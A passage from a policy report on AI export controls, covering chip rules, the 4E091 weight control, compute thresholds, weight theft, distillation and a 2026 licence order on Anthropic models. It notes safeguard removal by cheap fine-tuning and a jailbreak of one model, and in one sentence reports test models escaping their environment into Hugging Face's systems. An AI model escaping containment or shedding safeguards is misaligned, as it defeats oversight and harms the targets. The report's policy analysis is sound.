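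- **Use.** Waiting lists, usage limits, prices and the number of words served each day would show whether Chinese companies ration AI more than American ones do.
- **Timing.** If rented chips mattered, the gap should widen in the year or two after the November rule's grace period ends in February 2027.

The evidence so far is consistent with the chip controls having limited how much AI China could run, without denying it any particular capability for long. The controls probably also delayed China's best models by months rather than years.

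### What the controls cost

Nvidia's lost sales are the most visible cost. China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the ban of April 2025, a rough indication of the market Nvidia lost. Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market has fallen from over 95% to under 60%, according to Eye on China.

U.S. policy reversals made the loss worse. After the U.S. government promised in July 2025 to allow H20 sales again, Chinese authorities told companies not to buy the chip, citing security concerns, and Nvidia stopped making it, according to Brookings. The Trump administration approved H200 sales in December 2025, but Beijing also moved to block that chip, telling customs agents in January to stop imports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed on 22 April 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China.

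Chinese spending on AI chips that once went to Nvidia now goes to a domestic competitor, Huawei. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). It can spend part of that revenue on developing better chips.

Estimates of the total cost vary in quality. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts the disruption to chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars and says it will reduce their research budgets, but does not show how it got that figure. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, used data on individual companies and found that American suppliers lost $130 billion in stock market value after the government restricted exports to their Chinese customers. The suppliers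 also became less profitable and employed fewer people, and there was no sign that they replaced the lost customers with others in friendly countries. The study covers export controls on Chinese companies generally, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the chip rules.

The effect on research is harder to find. Nvidia sells chips faster than ever outside China, so it is unlikely to be short of research money. Companies that make chipmaking equipment may suffer more, because they have fewer customers and Chinese factories were among their biggest. American restrictions also did diplomatic harm. China responded by cutting off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, which American manufacturers need. Lutnick said in 2025 that the United States had to resume chip sales to restart those shipments.

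Lifting the controls would not undo most of their effects. Chinese companies have already moved work to Huawei's chips, and as long as Beijing discourages purchases of the H200, an American licence to sell it is worth little to Nvidia.

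## 2025–2026: model weights on the control list

Congress wanted controls on new technologies such as AI well before the first chip rule. ECRA, which became law in August 2018, requires the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not yet controlled. Officials have to consider whether other countries are developing the technology, how a control would affect American research, and whether the control would slow the technology's spread.

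That November, BIS asked the public to help it define emerging technologies. One of the 14 fields it listed was AI and machine learning, with examples as broad as neural networks, computer vision and speech processing. The request did not lead to a general control on AI.

Nobody could describe the dangerous part of AI software. Computer vision can help a missile find a ship or a phone sort photographs, and the code for the two may be much the same. An entry that named the technique would have covered both, along with software for hospitals, farms and car factories. Researchers had also published most of the methods, which put them outside the EAR. Supercomputers had a performance score, but in 2018 there was no accepted score for AI software.

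In January 2020, BIS began controlling one kind of AI software, which trains a neural network to find objects in satellite images and similar data. Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The control covered only software that had all of several listed features, including a graphical interface for marking examples of the object, so it did not cover a program that did the same job from typed commands. The rule was clear enough for exporters to follow, but it left almost all of AI uncontrolled.

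### The entry for model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used training computation to decide which model weights to control. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also sorted countries into tiers for chips, created entry 4E091 for the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more mathematical operations. BIS reasoned that, for a given model design, more training computation generally means better performance. Developers also plan how much computation to use before training starts, so they know early whether a model will need a licence.

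BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because weaker models were already stored worldwide and foreign developers could supply them. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make it much easier to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyber attacks. Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its safeguards more easily than a customer who can only send it questions.

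The entry required a licence for every destination, but a broad exception covered companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied countries. An American cloud company could keep controlled weights in its own data centre in Brazil without a licence if the data centre met BIS's security conditions. A Brazilian cloud company needed a licence to do the same, and BIS would probably have refused it. Nobody could use the exception to send weights to China or another arms-embargoed country.

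BIS also claimed authority over weights produced abroad on chips that were subject to the EAR. If a French company trained a large enough model in France on Nvidia chips, it could need American permission to give the weights to a Brazilian customer. Since nearly everyone training at that scale used such chips, the claim would have covered most of the world's closed frontier models, at least formally.

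The control had two large exclusions:

- It did not apply to open-weight models. In January 2025 BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. It mentioned small companies that build translation tools and independent researchers who study AI safety.
- It was not supposed to apply to closed models weaker than the best open one. A hostile buyer would have no reason to steal a weaker model when a better one was free to download.

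Under the second exclusion, the control would loosen as open models improved. If open models trail the best closed ones by four to nine months, a typical American model would have needed a licence for less than a year. This suited BIS's aim of controlling only the frontier, but it also let foreign developers decide how long each American model needed a licence.

The entry's wording did not quite match its aim. BIS compared the computation used to train the closed model with the amount needed to match the best open model using published methods. A company with better secret methods could train a model stronger than the best open one with less computation and still be exempt. BIS noted that closed developers had such methods.

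The control had little practical effect, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it. Entry 4E091 is still the most detailed attempt to write a general control on weights, and its drafters faced problems that anyone writing a replacement will also face.

### Counting the operations

The rule includes a worked method for estimating training computation. A weight is a number that the model multiplies by an input before adding the result to a running total. This makes two operations per weight each time data passes through the model. Training then requires a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights, which takes about four more. For a model with *N* parameters (another word for weights) trained on *D* tokens, the fragments of text that it reads, the total is therefore about

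operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, *N* should be the number it uses. DeepSeek V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

| Model | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | About a thirtieth |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38% |
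| An invented closed model | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Above the line |

*The last example is invented because developers of the largest closed models rarely publish these figures.*

DeepSeek V3 and Llama would have been exempt anyway because anyone can download their weights. But DeepSeek V3 shows how good a model could be with training compute far below the threshold.

Reaching 10^26 operations takes a lot of hardware. An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 30,000 H100s would take a little over three months. A foreign data centre can devote 757 H100s to Chinese companies before its supplier needs a licence, and those would take more than ten years.

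An American company can easily calculate the figure from its own records, but a government has to trust what the company reports. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European Union and the United States have both relied on self-reported figures, with no independent way to check them. The problem is worse for a model trained abroad, whose developer may not accept that American law applies.

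Ansari also notes that the computation used to train frontier models has been doubling about every six months. At that pace, a frontier training run in December 2026 would use around 14 times as much as one in January 2025. If better methods also halve the computation needed for a given ability every eight months, matching a January 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations would take only about 1.4 × 10^25 by then. A fixed threshold would soon apply to every new frontier model, including harmless ones, and miss smaller models with the abilities that had worried officials.

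### Ways around the threshold

**Fine-tuning**, or further training for a particular purpose, can change what a model will do with very little computation. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. Fine-tuned versions of a controlled closed model were still controlled. But someone could use up to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, or sometimes more, to fine-tune an open model without needing a licence. (BIS gave the limit as 2 × 10^25 in its explanation of the rule.) The higher figure is about two-thirds of the computation used to train Llama 3.1 405B, so the limit would not have affected someone who only wanted to remove safeguards.

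A developer could also avoid counting most of a model's training by building on an open model. Suppose a company took an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, added 2 × 10^25 of its own and kept the result secret. The total would be 1.1 × 10^26, but the new model would be exempt because the company's addition was small enough. The exemption was meant to protect ordinary businesses that adapt open models, and BIS could hardly have removed it without requiring many of them to get licences.

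Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, was harder to exempt because it can give a small model some of the abilities of a much larger one. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single closed model, BIS required the developer to add the closed model's training operations to the new model's total. A small model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations would become a controlled item if a fifth of them used such data from a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26, but not if only 9% did.

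This was a sensible way to stop an American company from exporting a distilled copy of its own best model. It would have worked poorly against an outsider, who would not know how much computation went into the original and would not intend to apply for a licence.

**Extra computation at run time** did not count, because the entry covered only training. A model often does better if it reasons for longer or tries a task many times. If it succeeds one time in ten and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 65% after ten attempts and 90% after 22. A stronger model that succeeds seven times in ten passes 90% after two. The owner of a weak model can therefore make up some of the difference by paying for more attempts, provided that failures do no harm and successes can be recognised.

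BIS acknowledged that better measures than training computation might become available and promised to consider them. One alternative is to test what a model can do, but the results depend on how much time and money the testers spend, which tools they give the model, and whether safeguards are switched on. A company also can't know the results before training. Training computation is a crude measure, but it may be the best way to choose which models officials should test.

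### Open release and Kimi K3

Open models were exempt partly because they were weaker than closed ones. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot, a company in Beijing, announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights by 27 July. Before the weights were out, the British and American governments, through UK AISI and CAISI, tested the model on two kinds of cyber task to check how far open models were still behind.

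The first test used ExploitBench, which contains 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. The second test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open model in June 2026 | Leading closed models |
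|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Much higher |
| Flaws that gave full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Attempts that completed the network attack | 1 of 10 | – | 6 or 7 of 10 for the strongest |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, especially on the hardest part of writing an exploit. Its single success on the network still matters because it shows that an open model could carry out a whole attack against a small, poorly defended company once someone had let it in. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model might do worse against a real company.

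The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but ordinary customers get those models with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and a closed model, the practical gap may therefore be smaller than the difference in scores.

An attacker could also afford more attempts. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government estimate that a full attempt at a simulated attack on a company network cost about £65 in early 2026. At that price, the 22 attempts in the earlier calculation would cost about £1,400, although a real company might notice the first few failed attempts.

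Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own evaluation of the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, testing them on short tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simulated networks. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, AISI found that the gap in cyber ability between open and closed models had shrunk during the year.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence that lets other companies run the model on their own machines. An American rule could have done little about this, since even 4E091 did not cover published weights. Other governments' main remaining options are to restrict the chips used for the next model or to help potential victims fix their systems before criminals find the flaws.

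### Theft

Someone who steals model weights gets the same file as a licensed buyer without applying for a licence. Export law may help to punish the thief if anyone can identify and arrest them, but preventing the theft depends on how well the developer guards the weights.

Weights have already leaked in a less guarded setting. In early 2023 Meta shared the first Llama models with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. Meta could not get them back, and it later released newer versions openly.

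In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five levels of security for weights. A developer at each level should be able to stop a more capable attacker:

1. amateurs;
2. professional hackers looking for easy targets;
3. organised criminals and disloyal employees;
4. routine operations by the most capable states;
5. those states' highest-priority operations.

The researchers doubted that any company could reach the fifth level without help from national security agencies. AI companies' statements about their defences suggest that they are still far from it. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted stricter security for its most capable model, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It aimed these measures mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and said that the most sophisticated state attackers were beyond their scope.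 Companies don't publish the details of their defences, so outsiders can't tell how good they are.

In this respect the Diffusion Rule was more useful than an ordinary licensing rule, because it came with a security standard for weights stored abroad. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in a database of AI laws, sets out the conditions. Companies had to keep controlled weights on machines that no other organisation used. Server rooms could not have windows, and guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Companies also had to vet anyone who could enter the data centre unescorted, and exclude people who had worked for the Chinese government or military.

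To prevent slow leaks, one condition required companies to limit the flow of data through every connection to the weights, and to take special precautions if the weights could get out in six months or less. A file of 2.8 terabytes, the size of Kimi K3 at one byte per parameter, would leak in six months at about 180 kilobytes a second. A popular chatbot probably sends its customers text faster than that, so a simple speed cap would have been unworkable for such a service. The rule instead allowed faster connections if they could carry only narrow kinds of request, such as a question and its answer.

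These conditions applied only to weights stored abroad under the rule. A company that kept all its weights in Virginia did not have to meet them, even though a foreign intelligence service could try to steal the weights there. Since BIS never enforced the rule, companies with data centres abroad did not have to meet the conditions either.

A more ambitious idea is to make stolen weights useless. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that controls what goes in and out. The weights would leave the enclosure only in encrypted form, and only approved chips could decrypt them. A foreign data centre could then run a developer's model without being able to copy it. Some encryption of this kind already exists, but the full design does not. Ansari cites an estimate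 that similar chip security would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, by which time today's frontier models will be long out of date.

### Copying a model through its answers

Through distillation, a company can copy a model's capabilities without obtaining its weights, because it needs only the model's answers. The copy is usually incomplete, and the company still needs a reasonably good model of its own and the chips to train it. But distillation can save it much of the time and money that the original developer spent finding out what works.

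In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to distill it. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have, which helps explain why such activity is hard to spot. The same month OpenAI told the House Select Committee on the CCP that DeepSeek was distilling American models. Both claims come from companies that compete with the firms they accused, and the evidence is mostly in records that outsiders can't see.

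Even if the accusations are correct, they do not show how much the Chinese models gained. Developers everywhere train on text that other models wrote, some of it collected from the internet. Moonshot's engineers also had to design and train a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, which nobody can do by copying answers alone.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation might explain why the model did poorly on exploits. This is speculation, since the government testers did not examine how Moonshot trained it, but it is plausible. American companies' safeguards block many requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on ordinary answers from those companies' models would see few good examples of exploit writing. If that is right, safeguards on closed models somewhat slow the spread of dangerous skills, in addition to stopping individual users.

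BIS deliberately left online access out of the 2025 rule so that customers around the world could use the best American models while the weights stayed in secure buildings. That made commercial sense, but the same access let companies distil a model by training their own on its answers. The rule does not cover those answers, because they are not weights. A company that distils a model may break its terms of service, and the developer can close the accounts. To stop distillation through export law, the government would have to license access to the model, which would also affect every honest foreign customer.

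### The case for controlling weights

The best argument for controlling weights is that one small file holds the result of so much expensive work. On the earlier assumptions, 10^26 operations take about 69 million hours on an H100, which would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour, excluding salaries, data and failed experiments. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at one byte each, would fit on a portable drive. A rival who gets the file has the model that day and avoids the whole cost of developing it.

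A control on closed weights also places little burden on most people. Only a few companies have such weights, and they already want to keep them secret. Customers can use the models online without receiving a copy of the weights. Because the companies' interests largely match the government's, a licence rule would change their behaviour less than the chip rules changed Nvidia's. Its main benefits would be a minimum security standard and a requirement that companies ask permission before putting their best weights in a risky place.

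None of this carries over easily to open release, where the developer wants everyone to have the file. Supporters of restrictions point out that a release can't be undone. If testers discover a dangerous ability six months later, the developer of a closed model can add a safeguard or withdraw it, but the developer of an open model can't recall the copies. Gomes replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models when a company offers fine-tuning as a service. This is true, but the company can see the requests and close the account, so the two cases are less alike than he suggests.

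His better argument is that if governments restricted small open models without offering a substitute, many users would probably turn to unofficial copies or to suppliers with less oversight. Researchers he cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and 30 of those offer AI chips. For users elsewhere, a small open model on their own computers may be the only alternative to sending data abroad.

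Open models also help defenders. In July 2026, several models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face used open-weight models in fighting off the attack. A defender can run such a model on private data without the risk that a supplier will refuse the request or lose permission to serve the model.

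The practical objection to a US restriction on open release is that many of the best open models are now Chinese. A US ban would stop American companies from competing with those models but leave the models available. Only the Chinese government can stop Moonshot from publishing its next set of weights, and it has begun to propose limits of its own. The US government could still reasonably ask American developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, since a delay of a few weeks does little harm and a release is permanent. A licence requirement would make more sense if an American developer wanted to publish a model well ahead of anything already available, because there would be no foreign substitute.

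## 2025–2026: know-how carried by staff and papers

Stolen weights go out of date, but someone who knows how a developer made them can help to make the next model. American export law treats this know-how differently depending on its form:

| Form of know-how | Example | Position under the EAR |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models | Outside the EAR |
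| Unpublished methods that someone could write down | A lab's recipe for mixing its training data | "Technology", but exporters generally need a licence only if it relates to a listed item, or because of who will use it and for what |
| Skill that people learn by working together | Noticing early that a training run is going wrong | Not an item. The rules cover only the information that a skilled person passes on |

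The BIS control list covers the technology for making advanced chips but has no general entry for methods of training AI models. An American lab can therefore usually send its unpublished training recipe to an office in London without a licence.

BIS has come closest to controlling skill with its October 2022 rule, which bars Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a licence. Officials don't have to show what information an engineer revealed, because the rule covers the work itself. But it does not apply to Dutch or Taiwanese engineers.

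### ASML's former engineers

In early 2025 a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers completed a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). By December the prototype could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip.

In 2019, China began an aggressive drive to recruit chip experts from abroad, with signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. Recently retired engineers were the best targets because they had the knowledge and fewer professional ties. Some recruits worked under false names. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, joined a Shanghai institute where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

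Reuters's two main sources, both anonymous, said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The project also needed hardware, for which it used second-hand parts from older ASML machines and export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, which is one way to record a skill so that others can study it.

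The optics remained the hardest part. ASML gets its optical systems from the German company Zeiss, whose mirrors take months to make. A former ASML engineer may know what a mirror has to do without knowing how Zeiss makes one. The Shenzhen team made its prototype many times larger than ASML's machine, which is about the size of a school bus.

Estimates of when China will succeed differ partly because they use different milestones. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, and people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) suggests the late 2030s as a starting point for forecasts of large-scale commercial production. ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006, and chipmakers began using them commercially in 2019. If China took the same 13 years from early 2025, it would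 reach commercial use in 2038. China could be faster because it knows that the technology works, or slower because ASML can draw on 5,100 suppliers.

News from October 2026 supports the later dates. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Commercial chipmaking needs at least 250 watts. Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within ten years.

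China is further ahead with the older immersion machines. Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* reported in July, citing a source, that a state-owned company had begun mass production, though its machines were still far from matching ASML's. The company reportedly planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

### Liang Mong-song

An earlier case shows how much a company may gain by hiring one senior engineer, and how slowly courts respond. Liang Mong-song, a research director at TSMC, left in 2009 and went on to teach at a Korean university backed by Samsung. He joined Samsung in July 2011, five months after his non-compete agreement with TSMC expired. Samsung was struggling to move from 28-nanometre chips to 20. Liang persuaded it to go straight to 14, and Samsung reached mass production about half a year before TSMC.

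TSMC sued Liang in 2011. Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung in August 2015, but only until the end of that year, according to the Taiwanese law firm TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). By then Samsung had its 14-nanometre process. TSMC had argued that even if Liang revealed no secrets, he could save Samsung time by advising it which direction to take. That is plausible, and a confidentiality agreement could not easily prevent such advice.

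In 2017 Liang moved to China's SMIC, where he helped speed up five generations of development, from 28 nanometres to 7, according to DIGITIMES. SMIC had thousands of other employees and strong state support, so nobody can say how much of this was his doing. He could not make up for SMIC's lack of EUV machines. SMIC is still at 7 nanometres, which TSMC reached in 2018. TSMC now makes chips at 2 nanometres.

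### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Trade-secret law is the main legal tool against employees who take written know-how. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to May 2023, he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that lets thousands of them work together as one supercomputer. While still at Google, he founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

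In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Both charges concern the same theft, but espionage also requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because he thought the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" (quoted in MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

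Each of the remaining counts carried up to ten years. Ding's lawyers argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and asked for three months of home confinement, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network.

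Trade-secret law can cover cases that export licensing can't. Prosecutors in this case needed neither an entry on a control list nor proof that any file had reached China. They could have brought the same theft charges against an American who took the files to a rival in Seattle. Companies can also sue, as TSMC did. Both prosecutions and lawsuits can protect AI training methods, which BIS has never managed to define for its list.

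However, trade-secret law usually acts after the damage is done. Ding had been copying files for a year before he downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, and prosecutors did not charge him until March 2024. A licensing system can keep someone from seeing the files at all. Trade-secret law also does not cover ordinary skill. California, home to most of the leading American labs, does not enforce non-compete agreements, so researchers can leave one lab and immediately join a competitor, as long as they take no trade secrets with them.

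The law is weakest abroad. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing its secrets, but he filed for bankruptcy and still works in Beijing with government support. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped an economic espionage case against a Chinese state-owned company after 15 years, according to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. In February 2026 the U.S. government also imposed its first sanctions under a 2022 law on intellectual property theft, according to Foley's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions*.

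### A strict rule inside a lab

BIS could try to protect AI know-how earlier by adding training methods to its control list, which would trigger the deemed export rule. A lab would then need a licence before many of its foreign employees could see those methods.

More than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, according to MacroPolo, a think tank cited by Graylin and Rosenwasser. MacroPolo looked at researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of their first degree as a stand-in for origin. This leaves out engineers who don't publish. Graylin and Rosenwasser also say that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born, but don't explain how this was measured.

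The deemed export rule exempts citizens and green-card holders, so figures on foreign-born staff don't support the conclusion that a ban on foreign nationals shuts most of the labs' engineers out of their own best models. If a lab has 1,000 researchers, 650 of them born abroad, and 350 of those have since become citizens or permanent residents, the rule covers 300.

Losing 300 people would still seriously harm the lab. It would have to block their access to shared code and keep them out of many meetings, or apply for licences that can take 90 days or more. Moving someone to another project might require a new application. Anthropic faced a similar problem when the June 2026 order covered its foreign employees. Rozenshtein thinks such controls would make it very difficult for American labs to recruit foreign researchers in the long run.

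Nationality is also a poor guide to who will take know-how abroad. BIS would treat a Chinese-born engineer who had become Canadian as Canadian, but China reportedly gave passports to some recruits who had become citizens of other countries and let them keep their foreign ones. A strict rule based on nationality could shut out a Chinese graduate who hopes to stay in California and miss a Canadian who is about to be recruited.

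### Papers and passports

American labs are keeping more of their know-how secret without a government order. Google published the transformer for anyone to use. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and training methods, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was delaying some strategically important papers on generative AI by six months.

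Leading Chinese labs have continued to publish more. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3 describes the model's design and how its engineers got the most out of restricted chips. In January 2025 the company released a paper on how it trained its R1 model to reason, and Nature published a peer-reviewed version that September. These papers are incomplete, since DeepSeek did not release its training data, but other developers can use the methods. Publishing also helps a company attract researchers and get outsiders to build on its models.

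The Chinese government has been more protective of AI researchers than of their papers. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Officials apparently worried that travellers might reveal confidential information, and that US authorities might detain them as bargaining chips. If officials were mainly worried about leaks, they seem to think that the country's researchers know a good deal that is not in their papers.

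Company secrecy almost certainly protects unpublished training methods more than any American state control does, because no general licence requirement covers them. Even so, secrecy may not be very effective. Chinese models are only about four to nine months behind, which suggests that secret methods leak, matter less than chips, or are not very hard to rediscover. Distillation may also recover some of their benefits. In chipmaking, state controls probably matter more, since former employees still need machines that governments won't let them buy.

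Companies also keep secrets for commercial reasons. A lab may worry more about a competitor in San Francisco than about the Chinese military, and it can publish whatever it likes once that suits its business.

### Whether to control know-how

The argument for controlling know-how is still that it outlasts any one machine, as the Bucy report said in 1976. With AI, know-how can also replace machines. If a developer with 100,000 chips learns a method that halves the computation needed for training, it can do the work of 200,000 chips without any more crossing a border. The developer can also use the method to train later models.

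*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this reasoning much further. They propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Because better algorithms would undermine that limit, they would also ban some AI research. To check compliance, governments would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, among other methods. The plan would stop everyone rather than keep one country ahead, but it suggests how intrusive a serious control on ideas would have to be.

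An export control would be less intrusive but harder to define. A broad entry for "methods of training AI models" would cover much ordinary software work, while a narrow one would have to describe, in a public control list, the secret it protected. NSDD-189, Reagan's 1985 directive, offers little help because it excludes proprietary work.

Controls on know-how would hurt the United States more than most countries because it gains far more AI researchers from abroad than it could easily replace, and a rule that made their work harder would help foreign recruiters. The case for protecting a few secrets well is stronger. ASML lets only selected employees see its EUV knowledge, and the Dutch government is developing rules that would require research institutions to screen people before giving them access to sensitive technology. An AI lab could likewise select and screen the small group that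 knows its whole training recipe, without restricting everyone else. But screened employees keep what they know when they retire, which is when recruiters for the Shenzhen project found ASML's engineers easiest to hire.

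## 2026: Washington and Beijing control the models themselves

In the summer of 2026, BIS was not enforcing its control on model weights and had never written a general control on training methods. In June, the US government required a licence for foreigners to use two finished AI models. In October, China proposed controls that would cover AI technology leaving the country but let foreigners keep using Chinese models online.

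### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 2 June President Trump issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releases of the companies' most advanced models. A week later Anthropic announced Fable 5, which became the more widely used model, and the more specialised Mythos 5.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence to export either model or to give access to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

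Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign. An internet address shows roughly where a user is but not their citizenship, and the EAR treats a French engineer as foreign whether she is visiting Ohio or at home in Lyon. Other companies with foreign staff and customers had also built the models into their products. Within hours, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans the letter did not restrict.

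Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. According to Mayer Brown, it let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, and let Anthropic's foreign staff work on it again. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Officials could now approve an organisation as a whole instead of checking the nationality of everyone who worked there.

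The second letter left the restriction on Fable 5 in place, but the government soon lifted that too. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic restored international access on 1 July with tighter safeguards, while Mythos 5 was available only to approved American institutions. The shutdown of Fable 5 was much shorter than the 90 days Commerce can take to decide on an ordinary licence application.

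### Two accounts of the trigger

The government and Anthropic disagree about why this happened, and Rozenshtein sets out both accounts. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both the company and the government had demonstrated a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the weakness could make a cyber weapon usable, and the government reluctantly turned to export law after Anthropic refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model.

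Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow way past the safeguards, which revealed a few minor vulnerabilities. It also said that the government had known about these before the release, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same issue.

Both sides accept that someone got past the safeguards. They disagree about how much that person could then do, and whether other models already made the same things possible. If a foreign attacker could do the same work with GPT-5.5, the letter achieved very little. If Fable 5 enabled much more, even a few weeks' delay may have been valuable, because software makers could use the time to fix flaws. Testing both models on the same tasks would do much to settle the question.

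Officials had good reason to take the warning seriously. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that in eighteen months the best public AI models had gone from almost no progress in attacking a simulated company network to completing more than half of the attack. Woodward and Rogoyski cite these results, but also warn that AI companies compete for investors partly by announcing how dangerous their models are. The British government had no such motive for publishing its results. Mayer Brown calls the order's reach unprecedented, but accepts that the public record gives some factual basis for BIS's judgement that foreign military intelligence might misuse the models.

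The government's choice of target is harder to defend. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was already fighting Anthropic over the military's use of Claude, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to drop the company. This doesn't prove that Commerce acted out of spite. Sacks offers another explanation, that Anthropic had refused a reasonable request.

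Anthropic did not object to such a power in principle. In an essay published days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside testers found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Commerce used much the same power without publishing any criteria.

### The two legal grounds

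The letter relied on section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA and section 744.22(b) of the EAR.

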